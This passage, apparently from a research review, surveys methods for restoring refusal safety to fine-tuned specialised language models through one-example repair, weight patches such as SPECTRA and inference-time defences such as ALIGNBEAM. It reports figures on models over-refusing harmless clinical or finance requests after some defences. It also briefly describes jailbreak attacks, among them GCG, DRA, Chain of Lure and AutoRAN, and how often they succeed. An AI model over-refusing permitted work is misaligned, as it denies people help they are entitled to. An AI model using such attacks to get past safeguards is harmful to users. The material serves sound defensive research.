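| Mistral-7B | SQL | 23.6 | 34.5 | 17.0 | 85.6, 85.4 |
| Mistral-7B | GSM8K | 23.6 | 29.4 | 16.4 | 51.5, 51.2 |
| Mistral-7B | Samsum | 23.6 | 45.2 | 18.5 | 62.4, 62.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | SQL | 12.1 | 27.0 | 9.7 | 99.2, 99.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | GSM8K | 12.1 | 14.5 | 9.1 | 80.9, 80.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Samsum | 12.1 | 33.9 | 10.3 | 73.9, 73.6 |

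No model lost more than 0.3 points on its task. The repair also worked after deliberate attacks. Training on 100 harmful examples raised the attack success rate to between 95.5 and 98.8 per cent, and repair with the single refusal then lowered it to 0.0 per cent for Llama, 16.4 for Mistral and 10.0 for Qwen. GPT-4.1 had an attack success rate of 12.4 per cent after training on database queries. The same repair with ten examples, the minimum that OpenAI's service accepts, reduced that rate to zero.

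On Llama-2-7B-Chat, the repair took 0.02 GPU-hours, or 72 seconds. The other methods that Zhang, He and colleagues tested took between 0.04 and 2.45 hours more than ordinary fine-tuning. At $3 an hour, the slowest adds less than $8 to the cost.

It is unclear whether the 72 seconds include the search for the best example among 256 candidates. This matters little to a deployer, who can use the published example. Single refusals from three other datasets, or written by four other models, gave similar results. The subject of the refusal mattered more. After an attack with harmful data, a refusal to write malware left Llama-2's attack success rate at 16.4 per cent, and a refusal to give tailored financial advice left it at 15.2 per cent. Refusals of broadly worded requests brought it to 0.3 per cent or lower.

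To explain why so little data is enough, Zhang, He and colleagues split the gradient for a single refusal into separate directions and measured the strength σᵢ of each. The share of the gradient's energy in the strongest k directions is

(σ₁² + … + σₖ²)/(σ₁² + … + σᵣ²),

where r is the total number of directions. In Llama-3.1-8B, the strongest 20 accounted for 92 per cent. These directions largely overlapped with those they found by averaging over the whole set of safety examples, so one refusal pushes the weights much the same way as hundreds do. This fits Guo and colleagues' finding that a fine-tuned model still recognises harmful requests and has mainly lost the last step towards a refusal.

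They also prove, under assumptions about the shape of the loss, that the number of training steps needed depends on how few directions matter, not on the size of the model. These assumptions are common in theory but hard to check in a real network. The experiments are consistent with the result, as Llama-2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters all recovered within ten passes.

This result shows that someone whose downloaded model has lost its refusals does not need large computing resources or much safety data to repair it. The clinic-software firm has the weights, so it could try the repair today.

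But every model in these experiments started with safety training, and the repair returned each to roughly its original level or somewhat better. Mistral's attack success rate started at 23.6 per cent and never fell below 14. The model card for the real MedLlama-3-8B lists an unaligned parent, so such a model may have no refusals for the example to restore. Nobody has shown that one example can teach a model to refuse from scratch. The tests also lacked a set of harmless requests that look suspicious, so over-refusal could have risen despite good scores in maths and general knowledge.

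Over-refusal did appear in a variant that writes the safety directions directly into the model's weights. At strengths below about 0.8, the model still answered many harmful requests, and above 1.2 it began to refuse harmless ones.

### Safety in medicine, law and finance

Zhang, He and colleagues scored harmfulness with HEx-PHI and AdvBench, which contain general requests for help with crime, violence and similar harms. A clinic's model should refuse those requests, but it should also refuse to help a patient invent symptoms to get an opioid, while still telling a nurse the drug's maximum dose. None of the one-shot experiments tested such distinctions. Training on a refusal of financial advice worked poorly, which shows that learning to refuse in one field doesn't reliably carry over to general harm. Whether a general refusal carries over to a particular field is an open question.

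Data for answering that question are scarce in some fields. For medicine, Chhabra and colleagues could use an existing set of dangerous requests, MedSafeEval. For law and finance, they had to build their own. They asked Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro for 2,000 candidate prompts in each field, then filtered and labelled them by hand, which left 201 for law and 142 for finance.

The same procedure could produce training data, so the data is scarce partly because making it takes labour. If a firm kept about one candidate in ten, as happened with the law prompts, it would need nearly 10,000 candidates to get 1,000 examples. A lawyer spending 30 seconds on each would need about 83 hours to read them. That may overstate the work, because Chhabra and colleagues may have discarded usable prompts to keep their set small. But preference training also needs a better and a worse answer to every prompt, and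 an expert would have to check both.

The firm also needs ordinary medical data for the task loss. It may not be able to get the supplier's data, but there are public sets of medical questions, many of them multiple-choice exams. When Vishnubhotla and colleagues trained models on tasks with one-word or one-letter answers, some began to answer harmful requests with a single letter too. A firm that used exam questions to preserve its model's medical knowledge could therefore damage the model's ability to write to patients.

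### Knowing whether it worked

A firm that tests its model only with plainly worded harmful requests can easily miss a safety fault. Chhabra and colleagues studied a medical version of Llama-2-7B-Chat that, before any repair, answered none of 100 such requests from AdvBench. But GCG, an automated attack that adds specially chosen text to a request, succeeded against it 31 per cent of the time.

Automatic judges can also label harmless answers unsafe. Llama Guard, Meta's guard model, did this with many of the one-letter answers in Vishnubhotla and colleagues' experiments. Even with normal answers, a judge that tests for harm and one that tests for compliance could support different conclusions about the same model. Vishnubhotla and colleagues' test of 1,840 harmful prompts left out the 250 harmless prompts in XSTest, one of its sources, so it couldn't detect over-refusal either.

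Averages can also hide failures, since *Beyond Average Safety* (2026) proves that a model can keep its average loss of safety within a set limit and still become less safe on a substantial fraction of prompts. Suppose a firm has 1,000 safety prompts and allows the average safety loss to rise by 0.1. The model would pass if the loss rose by 2 on fifty prompts and stayed the same on the rest, even though the probability of the safe answer on those fifty would have fallen to about a seventh of what it was.

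Passing every prompt in a small test doesn't show that a model's failure rate is close to zero. If a model fails none of n independent prompts, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95 per cent confidence. For the 142 finance prompts this is 2.1 per cent, which is a lot for a product with thousands of users.

Choosing the best of 36 runs can also make a model look safer than it is. Suppose all 36 models answer 5 per cent of harmful requests and the firm tests each on 200 prompts. By luck alone, the best-scoring model will typically appear to answer about 2 per cent. The firm therefore needs to test the chosen model on a second set of prompts that it did not use to make the choice.

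Finally, the firm has to check that the model is still good at medicine. Chhabra and colleagues used the public tests MedMCQA and PubMedQA for medicine, FinanceBench for finance and two LegalBench tasks for law. These tests will reveal a large loss of knowledge, but they don't measure whether a draft reply to a worried patient is accurate, complete and kind. The firm has to write a test for that itself, because only the firm knows what its product must do.

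### Which part of the cost binds

Rough assumptions are enough to compare the items on the clinic-software firm's bill.

| Item | Assumption | Cost |
|---|---|---:|
| Training data | 1,000 examples, three minutes of a clinician's time each | 50 hours |
| Private tests | 500 questions, five minutes each | 42 hours |
| Reading answers | 200 from each of five finalists, one minute each | 17 hours |
| Running the search | An engineer for two weeks | 80 hours |
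| Computing | 36 runs of training and testing | $160 |

At $60 an hour, the 189 hours of work cost about $11,300, roughly seventy times as much as the computing. The individual guesses could be well off and labour would still cost more than computing. Gan and colleagues are therefore right that cost constrains this firm, but they emphasise computing when most of the cost is labour.

If the firm needs the full search, its first obstacle is expertise, because nobody on its staff has tuned a model. It could hire someone, but published recipes would give that person limited help. Vishnubhotla and colleagues compared two widely cited methods for safer LoRA training and found that the original experiments differed in the layers they trained, the learning rates, the number of passes, the harmful questions and the judges. Switching to an inference-time method might not avoid the problem, because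 Chhabra and colleagues argue that steering hidden states also needs careful tuning for each model.

If the one-example repair works, the firm can skip the training data and nearly all of the engineering. It still has to write the tests and read some of the answers, which takes about 45 hours, although the training run itself takes about a minute. Testing is the only part of the work that remains with every cheaper training method. Data become the tighter constraint in law and finance, where there are few public prompts and the firm needs qualified people to write more.

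Computing resources are a limiting factor only for the largest models, such as Llama 3.1 405B, and for those, memory is a bigger problem than running time. Even for a short run, the firm would need someone who could split the model across several machines.

A firm that moves to a new version of the supplier's model has to pay part of these costs again. It can reuse its training data and private tests, but it has to retrain, read a fresh sample of answers and, in some fields, seek regulatory approval again. It may also have to search for new settings if the old ones don't suit the new model. A firm that has downloaded the model can put this off by staying on the old version, but it then goes without the supplier's improvements.

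## Can safety be restored by editing released weights without retraining?

A weight patch avoids even the minute of training that the one-example repair needs. This saves almost no money for a small model. The better reasons to use a patch are that the same one can be applied to many models with a common ancestor, and that some patches are easy to remove. However, most patches copy something from an aligned ancestor, which a deployer may not have.

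### The refusal direction

Many patches, including the Safety Direction Adapter, rely on a *refusal direction*. At a chosen layer and token it is

r = (average hidden state on harmful prompts) − (average hidden state on harmless prompts).

Suppose hidden states had only two numbers and the averages were (3, 1) and (1, 1). Then r would be (2, 0), because only the first number differs between the two kinds of prompt. Real hidden states have thousands of numbers, but the subtraction works the same way.

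Each layer and token position gives a different candidate for the direction r. Chhabra and colleagues compute the candidates from 128 harmful and 128 harmless prompts, then use another 32 of each to find the one that most strongly controls refusals. They reject candidates that have a large effect on answers to harmless prompts. They scale the chosen direction to a length of 1, so that a separate setting determines the patch's strength.

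### SPECTRA

Their patch, SPECTRA (short for spectral refusal alignment), changes one or two tables of weights in a single layer. Let W be one of these tables, x its input and h = Wx its output. The simplest patch would be W + α r rᵀW, where α is the strength. This strengthens whatever part of the output already lies along r, on harmless prompts as well as harmful ones. SPECTRA limits the change to the part of W that is most active on harmful prompts:

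1. Run harmful prompts through the specialised model and collect the inputs to W as the columns of a table X.
2. Find the ρ directions that account for most of the output WX, using a standard method called singular value decomposition, and make them the columns of U.
3. Compute W̃ = UUᵀW, which keeps the output along those directions and drops the rest.
4. Replace W with W′ = W + α r rᵀW̃.

For any input x, the new output is

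h′ = W′x = h + β r, where β = α rᵀUUᵀh.

The patched table therefore acts like a steering method that doesn't need a classifier to decide which prompts are harmful. It adds a multiple of r to the output, and the multiple depends on the prompt. If α is 0.1, a harmful prompt with rᵀUUᵀh = 8 adds 0.8r, while a harmless prompt with rᵀUUᵀh = 0.5 adds 0.05r.

This works only if harmless prompts produce little output in the directions that SPECTRA keeps. Chhabra and colleagues kept 2,096 of 4,096 directions for the medical and finance versions of Llama-2, and 3,096 for the law version. Dropping the rest can't screen out most harmless activity by itself, so the choice of r matters a great deal.

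The table shows attack success rates before and after the patch, both on harmful requests about medicine, law or finance (the field requests) and under the automated attack GCG. The last column gives the change in refusals across 1,000 ordinary instructions.

| Model | Field requests (%) | GCG (%) | False refusals (points) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama-2 medical | 28.8 → 11.6 | 31 → 6 | +0.2 |
| Llama-2 law | 17.0 → 6.5 | 66 → 43 | −0.8 |
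| Llama-2 finance | 8.5 → 7.1 | 62 → 47 | +0.1 |
| Gemma-2 medical | 20.0 → 5.4 | 36 → 0 | +0.3 |
| Gemma-2 finance | 71.8 → 7.0 | 66 → 1 | +1.3 |

The Gemma models improved most. For the Llama finance model, the change on field requests is only two prompts out of 142, which could easily be chance. None of the Llama models answered plainly worded harmful requests before the patch, so their results provide little evidence about whether it can restore refusals that have been completely lost. The Gemma finance model provides better evidence, because its attack success rate on plainly worded requests fell from 21 per cent to zero. These requests came from AdvBench, as did some of the prompts used to find r, but the field requests came from elsewhere.

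The patch only slightly reduced the models' skill. Both medical models kept the same scores on two medical tests, and the largest loss was 5 points, for the Gemma finance model on a set of yes-or-no questions. ROSI, another method that injects a safety direction into the weights, raised false refusals on ordinary instructions by an average of 7.5 points, compared with 0.2 for SPECTRA. However, this is an easy test of over-refusal, because a model could answer every ordinary instruction and still refuse questions from clinic staff about overdoses and lethal drug interactions.

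### Why the ancestor's direction worked better

A deployer could compute r from the specialised model itself instead of its ancestor. Chhabra and colleagues tried this on the medical Llama-2, using the simpler patch that changes the whole table. At the layer where the medical model's refusal direction was strongest, the ancestor's direction reduced GCG's success rate from 31 to 4 per cent, while the medical model's own direction reduced it only to 25 per cent.

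The choice of layer also mattered. Fine-tuning had moved the best layer for finding the direction from the 14th to the 13th, and GCG still succeeded 20 per cent of the time when the ancestor's direction at the 14th layer was used. A deployer therefore has to examine both models, even though r comes from only one of them.

After fine-tuning, both directions had lost about a quarter of the signal that the 13th layer normally adds on harmful prompts, mostly because earlier layers were passing it weaker inputs. Damage to the model's own direction therefore does not seem to explain the difference. At the last token of the prompt, just before the model starts its answer, SPECTRA's update along the ancestor's direction was much stronger for harmful prompts than for harmless ones, while the update along the model's own direction differed little between the two. This analysis covers one medical model,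 so other specialised models may behave differently.

### One adapter for many descendants

SPECTRA needs a separate calculation for every specialised model. The Safety Direction Adapter from Han and Takahashi uses only the aligned ancestor, and the same patch then serves all its descendants. For a safety direction v of length 1, the change is

ΔW = λ v(vᵀW),

where λ is the strength. Because everyone in the family uses the same stored patch, W here has to be the ancestor's table. The change has the form of a LoRA adapter with r = 1, so for a table with 4,096 rows and columns it takes 8,192 numbers instead of 16.8 million. Standard software can load or remove it.

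The version that Han and Takahashi emphasise computes a separate direction for each layer. This takes one or two minutes on an old data-centre card for a model with 1 to 2 billion parameters. They tested it on the public models from their audit, using the same four scores. Positive numbers in the table are improvements, so a negative number under "Excess" means more over-refusal.

| Family | Safety | Cyber | Excess | General | Average |
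|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama-3.2-1B (8 models) | +8.5 | +2.9 | −2.1 | 0.0 | +2.3 |
| Qwen3-1.7B (4 models) | +3.5 | +9.0 | −1.9 | +0.7 | +2.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B (4 models) | +1.3 | +3.9 | −4.4 | +1.6 | +0.6 |
| Qwen3.5-27B (4 models) | +5.6 | +3.1 | −7.6 | −2.5 | −0.4 |

The small Llama models had fallen 4.2 points behind their ancestor on average, and the patch recovered 2.3 of those points, or about 55 per cent. The patch raised their safety score to 59.3, above the ancestor's 55.8, but recovered none of the general ability they had lost.

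For the small Qwen models, the patch recovered about 36 per cent of the average gap, but this figure is misleading. Their main problem was over-refusal, which the patch made slightly worse. The average rose mostly because the cyber score rose above the ancestor's, and the cyber labels were the least reliable in the audit. A version of the patch that used one direction for every layer raised the Qwen cyber score by 26.8 points, but it left the models accepting only 4.6 per cent of the harmless requests that looked suspicious, which would make them useless in a clinic.

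Results varied widely between models. Three of the eight small Llama models got worse overall. Sushi-Coder, the Qwen model with the largest safety loss in the audit, gained only 0.1 points on the four-score average. Han and Takahashi acknowledge that tuning the patch for each model would probably help, but they keep one setting per family so the adapter stays reusable.

The safety gain of 8.5 points also depends on the judges. Using only one of the audit's three judges can turn the small models' gain into a loss. In a few cases, the label changed although the opening of the answer hardly did. The experiment is therefore reasonable evidence that the patch can help, but the exact size of the gain is doubtful.

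### Adding, projecting and pruning

*Language Models are Homer Simpson!* (Bhardwaj, Anh and Poria, 2024) introduces RESTA, which adds a *safety vector* to all of a model's weights. The vector δ is the difference between the weights of the aligned ancestor and those of a copy deliberately made unsafe. The repaired weights are θ + γδ, where θ is the specialised model's weights and γ is the strength. RESTA doesn't retrain the specialised model, but making the unsafe copy takes a short training run on 100 harmful examples. With γ at 0.5, the average share of unsafe answers to 550 harmful questions fell from 22.2 to 4.7 per cent in fully fine-tuned versions of Llama-2-7B-Chat, and from 33.6 to 13.2 per cent in versions made with LoRA. The 100 examples came from the same set of questions, but tests on other sets also showed large falls. When Han and Takahashi applied RESTA to their eight small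 Llama models, it matched their own adapter's average gain of 2.3 points. It improved safety by 5.9 points, less than the adapter did, but it slightly reduced over-refusal, which might suit a clinic better.

*Safe LoRA* (Hsu, Lin and colleagues, 2024) edits the adapter that fine-tuning produced. For each layer, it subtracts the weights of an unaligned model from those of its aligned version to get a matrix V. It then replaces the adapter's change ΔW with CΔW, where C = VVᵀ/‖V‖, but only in layers where ΔW and CΔW differ by more than a set threshold. The method needs no prompts. After training on 100 harmful examples, Llama-2-7B-Chat with Safe LoRA had an average harmfulness score of 1.055 on a scale from 1 (safest) to 5 (worst). The best balance of safety and skill required changing about 11 per cent of the layers in that model and up to 35 per cent in Llama-3-8B-Instruct, so the threshold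 has to suit the model. The paper also gives an exact projection, but when V is square, that formula leaves ΔW unchanged whenever it can be calculated, so the approximate version above is the one to use.

*Antidote* (Huang, Bhattacharya and colleagues, 2024) runs harmful questions and answers through the fine-tuned model, scores each weight by its size multiplied by the strength of its input, and sets the highest-scoring weights to zero, usually the top 20 per cent. On Llama-2-7B, across training sets with different amounts of harmful data, this cut the average share of unsafe answers from 73.5 to 60.9 per cent and lowered task accuracy from 95.0 to 93.1 per cent. But it did not help when the training data contained nothing harmful, which is much closer to the case of a model specialised on ordinary clinical data. The share of unsafe answers was then 52.3 per cent without Antidote and 52.9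 per cent with it.

### When the clinic-software firm gets stuck

Every patch needs the specialised model's weights. The table shows what else each one requires.

| Patch | From the ancestor | Prompts or examples | Settings to choose |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPECTRA | The aligned ancestor's refusal direction | 160 harmful and 160 harmless prompts, plus harmful prompts to find the active part of W | Strength α and number of directions ρ, for each model |
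| Safety Direction Adapter | The aligned ancestor, or a ready-made adapter for its family | Several thousand harmful and harmless prompts | Strength λ, for each family |
| RESTA | The aligned ancestor and a short training run on it | About 100 harmful questions with harmful answers | Strength γ |
| Safe LoRA | Aligned and unaligned versions of the ancestor | None | Similarity threshold |
| Antidote | Nothing | About 2,000 harmful questions with harmful answers | Share of weights to remove |

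The clinic-software firm has the weights and could get the prompts from public datasets, but its model card doesn't list an ancestor. Comparing the model's weights with those of likely ancestors may not identify one if the supplier changed the weights heavily or merged several models. Guessing is risky because model families arrange their hidden states differently, and Han and Takahashi leave transfer between families to future work. If the firm can't identify the ancestor, it could still use Antidote, or SPECTRA with the model's own direction, but the evidence for both is much weaker.

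If the firm traces its model to an unaligned parent, as the card for the real MedLlama-3-8B would suggest, the parent has no refusal training to copy. The firm could instead take a direction from Meta's aligned version of the same Llama model. SPECTRA may do little in that case because it strengthens a signal the specialised model already produces, and a model that never learned to refuse may produce hardly any.

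The evidence on borrowing a patch from an aligned relative is mixed. Two of the small Llama models in the audit, Aegis-SFT-DPO and code-instruct, most likely started from the unaligned base. With the adapter from the aligned version, Aegis-SFT-DPO gained 6.5 points on average and code-instruct lost 2.0. Aegis-SFT-DPO had since been trained on safety data, which may have given the patch something to strengthen. The firm could try a borrowed patch on its medical model, but it would have no good reason to expect success before testing.

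A firm that used the same medical model through a hosting company could do none of this unless the host let it upload modified weights. A NoDerivatives licence would also stop the firm from sending a patched model to its clinics. The firm could send a removable adapter separately from the original weights, but the clinics would still combine the two, and the firm would need legal advice on whether that counts as sharing an adaptation.

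Editing the weights can also require knowledge of tuning. Chhabra and colleagues chose strengths from 0.01 to 0.1 for SPECTRA's attention tables. They describe this tuning as mild, but nobody at the firm has done it before. The firm could instead use the Safety Direction Adapter at its standard strength and accept the risk that its model is one of those that get worse. Either way, it would have to test the result.

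### Over-refusal, model size and determined attackers

Over-refusal is the most serious objection for a clinic, because staff will stop using a tool that often refuses to answer their questions. Chhabra and colleagues answer that SPECTRA's push is close to zero on harmless prompts, and their measurements support this for ordinary instructions. But Han and Takahashi tested harder prompts and found more over-refusal on average in all four families.

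The researchers attribute part of the problem to their choice of harmless prompts. In their main version, they calculated the harmless average using prompts from tests of over-refusal and general knowledge. They then tried ordinary instructions instead on two of the models that had done badly. Vikhr-Instruct went from losing 4.8 points on over-refusal to gaining 1.2. A Qwen model trained with harmful data went from losing 4.2 to gaining 4.5, though its safety gain shrank from 4.6 to 1.6. These results are encouraging, but the researchers picked both models because they were difficult cases, so the change still needs testing on the rest.

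Most of the experiments used models with fewer than 10 billion parameters. Chhabra and colleagues say their tests of longer conversations need repeating on larger models. Bhardwaj and colleagues wanted to test a 70-billion-parameter model but lacked the budget to explore their settings fully. Han and Takahashi tested models with up to 27 billion parameters, and the average gain disappeared at that size. Han and Takahashi argue that their study is still broader than earlier ones, which used a few models that the researchers had fine-tuned themselves.

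One of those earlier studies, *Locking Down the Finetuned LLMs Safety* (Zhu, Yang and colleagues, 2024), did test very large models, with up to 123 billion parameters. Its method, SafetyLock, takes safety directions from the aligned ancestor and adds them to selected parts of each descendant, either while the descendant runs or through a one-time edit. The attack success rate fell from 54.24 to 0.03 per cent, while the share of ordinary requests answered fell only from 99.4 to 98.1 per cent. On the eight public Llama models, however, Han and Takahashi found that SafetyLock improved safety by 5.8 points but worsened over-refusal by 13.8. They used a fixed strength without tuning it for these models, which may have put SafetyLock at a disadvantage. Another likely reason is that SafetyLock makes the same adjustment whatever the prompt. The size objection matters less to the clinic-software firm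 than to others, since its model has only 8 billion parameters.

Patches may also fail against people who adapt their attacks to them. Han and Takahashi do not claim robustness to such attacks. They tested fixed prompts and left automated attacks such as GCG for later work. They also plan to release their adapters in stages, after a review of possible misuse, so a deployer may have to compute its own.

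Chhabra and colleagues also ran GCG directly against the patched models. It still succeeded 43 per cent of the time on the Llama law model and 47 per cent on the finance model, and they accept that a sufficiently adaptive attack could probably get around SPECTRA. The clinic-software firm faces a similar risk, because anyone can download the unpatched medical model, develop an attack on it and try the same text on the firm's product.

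## How do inference-time safety methods work on specialised models?

The clinic-software firm can also leave the medical model's weights unchanged and apply a safety method to each request as it arrives. These inference-time methods differ mainly in whether they use the text alone, the model's token probabilities or its hidden states. Methods with access to more of the model can intervene in more ways, but the published results don't show that more access always makes the model safer.

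### Safety prompts and guard models

A *safety prompt* is an instruction, placed before every request, that tells the model to refuse anything dangerous. Chawla and colleagues tested one on the base version of Llama-3.1-8B and compared it with several other defences. The table gives refusal rates in per cent. The last two columns are for harmless requests, so lower rates are better there. OR-Bench-Hard consists of 855 harmless requests that look dangerous.

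| Defence | HarmBench-Standard | AdvBench | Sorry-Bench | OR-Bench-Hard (harmless) | JailbreakBench (harmless) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 15.0 | 17.5 | 10.9 | 11.0 | 10.0 |
| Safety prompt | 10.2 | 15.6 | 15.2 | 14.7 | 10.0 |
| Fixed refusal opening | 82.0 | 97.7 | 63.0 | 23.7 | 29.0 |
| Llama Guard on requests | 98.2 | 99.4 | 85.5 | 34.5 | 38.0 |
| Llama Guard on answers | 98.2 | 99.4 | 83.4 | 34.6 | 39.0 |
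| ALIGNBEAM | 79.6 | 94.4 | 61.4 | 22.3 | 26.0 |

On HarmBench-Standard and AdvBench together, the model refused 14.3 per cent of harmful requests with the safety prompt and 16.9 per cent without it. On Sorry-Bench, the prompt helped a little. Chawla and colleagues conclude that system prompts are not a reliable fix, but they tested a base model, which has had no training in following instructions, so their result is weak evidence about a specialised model that does follow them. A safety prompt takes very little effort to try, so the clinic-software firm should test one before anything more elaborate.

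A *fixed refusal opening* starts the answer with words such as "I cannot comply with that request because" and lets the model continue. The scoring method searches answers for standard refusal phrases. Since this opening contains one, the scores presumably cover only the text after it. The opening worked very well on harmful requests, but a nurse who asked an ordinary question would also get an answer that began with a refusal, even if the model then answered the question.

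Llama Guard blocked more harmful requests than the other methods, but it also blocked more harmless ones. The unprotected model already declined 10 or 11 per cent of harmless requests, so Llama Guard raised that rate by 23 to 29 percentage points. Chawla and colleagues suggest that this happens because harmless requests in a specialised field share words with harmful ones, such as the names of drugs or financial instruments. That would be a serious problem for a clinic, where a large share of questions mention a drug.

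According to an appendix to the same paper, Llama Guard blocks nearly every harmless request of this kind, which is far worse than the refusal rates in the table suggest. The appendix bases this on a second measure, on which Llama Guard scores 2.6 per cent or less on OR-Bench-Hard. But Meta's aligned Llama scores only 1.5 per cent on that measure, so it probably counts unsafe answers, not permitted ones, and the table's refusal rates are more reliable.

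### Adding a risk report to the request

A guard model usually makes a yes-or-no decision. Safety Context Injection, from Xu and colleagues, also passes the guard's assessment to the main model. In the lighter design, a guard model with 4 billion parameters labels each request as safe, unsafe or controversial and names the type of risk. An unsafe label triggers a refusal. Otherwise, the main model receives a short report with the label and risk type before it answers.

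The heavier design replaces the guard with an agent that investigates the request using three kinds of tool. One extracts the people, objects and relationships in the request, another searches for the wording of known jailbreaks, and a third runs classifiers for categories such as hate speech and self-harm. After each result, the agent decides whether to use another tool or stop. When it stops, it blocks the request, allows it, or flags it with a clear caution and leaves the decision to the main model.

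Xu and colleagues tested both designs against five kinds of jailbreak. These are the attack success rates, in per cent, for the final answers of Qwen3-Thinking on AdvBench. The last two columns show the agent running on two different models.

| Attack | No defence | Light design | Agent on DeepSeek-V3.2 | Agent on GPT-OSS-20B |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| DarkCite (invented citations) | 82 | 20 | 7 | 25 |
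| DRA (a disguised request that the model reassembles) | 98 | 67 | 1 | 15 |
| Chain of Lure, one message (a story) | 75 | 46 | 7 | 26 |
| Chain of Lure, several messages | 100 | 69 | 54 | 50 |
| AutoRAN (automated hijacking of the model's reasoning) | 88 | 70 | 54 | 27 |

The light design left more than half of the answers unprotected against three of the five attacks. The agent did much better against disguised requests, but about half of the longer conversations still got past it.

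These rates overstate the danger in at least one case. Xu and colleagues count an attack as successful when the answer shows no sign of refusal, and a separate judge rates the answer's harmfulness from 1 to 5. DarkCite succeeded against the undefended Qwen model 82 per cent of the time, but the average harm rating was 1.00, the lowest possible, so the judge found nothing harmful in the answers. The harm ratings are also more useful for AutoRAN, where the light design cut the average from 2.77 to 1.30 although most attacks still counted as successful.

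The experiment protected four general models from DeepSeek and Alibaba, all of which already had safety training. A risk report works by prompting a model to do something it has already learned to do. A specialised model that never learned to refuse might answer despite the warning, much as the base Llama failed to follow its safety prompt. Outright blocking would still work, because it doesn't depend on the main model.

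### Mixing the scores of two models

Methods that use token probabilities intervene while the model is writing. Nudging uses the specialised model's next token when that model is confident. When the probability of its most likely token falls below a threshold, a guidance model supplies the token instead. With a threshold of 0.4, for instance, Nudging would keep a token with a probability of 0.9 and replace one with a probability of 0.3. BlendIn, an earlier method from Gan and colleagues, mixes the two models' probabilities, giving the guidance model more influence when the specialised model is less confident.

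Nudging and BlendIn both assume that a model will be less confident when it is about to produce something harmful. Gan and colleagues point out that a specialised model may be most confident where its training was most thorough. A coding model can write malware fluently, and a medical model can name a dangerous drug combination without any drop in its probabilities. In such cases, neither method would change the harmful answer.

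ALIGNBEAM, from Chawla and colleagues, avoids this assumption by mixing the first few tokens of every answer, however confident the specialised model is. It also solves a practical problem. Model families divide text into different tokens, so the list of probabilities from one model doesn't line up with the list from another. ALIGNBEAM gets round this by going through ordinary text:

1. Both models read the request, and the guidance model lists its 50 most likely next tokens.
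2. The system turns each of those tokens into text and looks the text up in the specialised model's vocabulary. If the text matches a single token there, the system keeps it. If it splits into several, as about 12 per cent do between families, the standard version drops it.
3. Each remaining token gets the score αp + (1 − α)q, where p is its probability under the guidance model, q is its probability under the specialised model, and α is usually 0.5. The system then rescales the scores so that they add up to 1.
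4. The three best tokens become the openings of three candidate answers. The system extends each one by five more tokens in the same way.
5. The specialised model finishes all three answers on its own.
6. A small language model rates each answer for harm from 1 to 5, and the user receives the safest.

Suppose a user asks for a lethal dose. The guidance model gives "I" a probability of 0.8 and "Sure" 0.05, while the medical model gives them 0.1 and 0.6. With α at 0.5, the scores are 0.45 and 0.325, so the best candidate starts with "I" and probably continues as a refusal. Any word outside the guidance model's top 50 gets no score, even if the medical model gives it a high probability. This has little effect on the opening of a refusal, but it could be a problem for an answer that has to begin with a technical term.

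The table shows refusal rates before and after ALIGNBEAM, in per cent, with Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct as the guidance model.

| Model | HarmBench-Standard | HarmBench-Contextual | AdvBench | Sorry-Bench | WildJailbreak |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| MedLlama-3-8B | 16.8 → 78.4 | 9.7 → 69.4 | 40.2 → 91.7 | 18.0 → 63.2 | 14.1 → 16.2 |
| Finance-Llama3-8B | 23.4 → 79.6 | 30.6 → 80.6 | 29.6 → 94.8 | 55.2 → 65.7 | 42.7 → 33.2 |
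| DeepSeek-Math-7B-Instruct | 12.6 → 63.5 | 9.7 → 61.3 | 11.2 → 80.6 | 13.2 → 45.0 | 11.5 → 15.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 15.0 → 79.6 | 8.1 → 79.0 | 17.5 → 94.4 | 10.9 → 61.4 | 13.3 → 19.7 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 61.7 → 80.8 | 37.1 → 71.0 | 91.9 → 95.8 | 39.5 → 63.4 | 16.1 → 20.9 |

These are large gains for models that mostly began without safety training, and they suggest that a deployer can use an unrelated model to make a specialised one refuse harmful requests. The mathematics model was the hardest to change. After six mixed tokens, it often produced a refusal and then gave the harmful answer anyway. Chawla and colleagues extended the mixing to 20 tokens, which made this less common but did not eliminate it.

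The medical model also did better on the 900 harmful medical requests from the earlier test. Llama Guard classified 96.8 per cent of its answers as safe, up from 77.3 per cent. The phrase search found refusals in 34.4 per cent, up from 15.3 per cent.

However, much of this benefit may be available without the second model. On Llama-3.1-8B, the fixed refusal opening produced slightly more refusals than ALIGNBEAM on every harmful set in the earlier table. A separate judge rated 91.6 per cent of the answers to HarmBench-Standard harmless with each method. ALIGNBEAM refused fewer harmless requests, but only by 1.4 points on OR-Bench-Hard and by three requests out of 100 on JailbreakBench.

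### Over-refusal, disguised requests and accuracy

The guidance model's tendency to refuse harmless requests carries over to the model it guides. With ALIGNBEAM, Llama-3.1-8B refused 22.3 per cent of the harmless requests in OR-Bench-Hard, twice as many as before. On XSTest its refusals rose from 5.6 to 40.0 per cent. Only 250 of the 450 XSTest prompts are harmless, so some of those refusals were correct, although Chawla and colleagues count them all as over-refusal.

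The choice of guidance model makes a considerable difference. A base model from the Qwen2.5 family declined 62.8 per cent of the harmless prompts in OR-Bench-Hard when paired with an aligned model of half a billion parameters, but 41.1 per cent when paired with one of 7 billion. The larger guidance model also stopped more harmful requests. For a clinic, the savings from using a very small guidance model are therefore not worth the worse results.

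Disguised requests are ALIGNBEAM's main weakness. Refusals on WildJailbreak rose by an average of 1.5 points across the five models, compared with 53.4 points on AdvBench. Chawla and colleagues explain that an answer to a disguised request can start out harmless and turn harmful later, when the guidance model no longer influences it. A small guidance model may also not recognise that a disguised request is harmful.

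On WildJailbreak, the phrase search even found fewer refusals from the finance model after ALIGNBEAM than before. The separate judge also rated slightly fewer of the model's answers acceptable, 41.4 per cent compared with 43.2 per cent before. The paper argues that the search missed new refusals because they use other words, but the judge's ratings don't support its claim that the model became safer.

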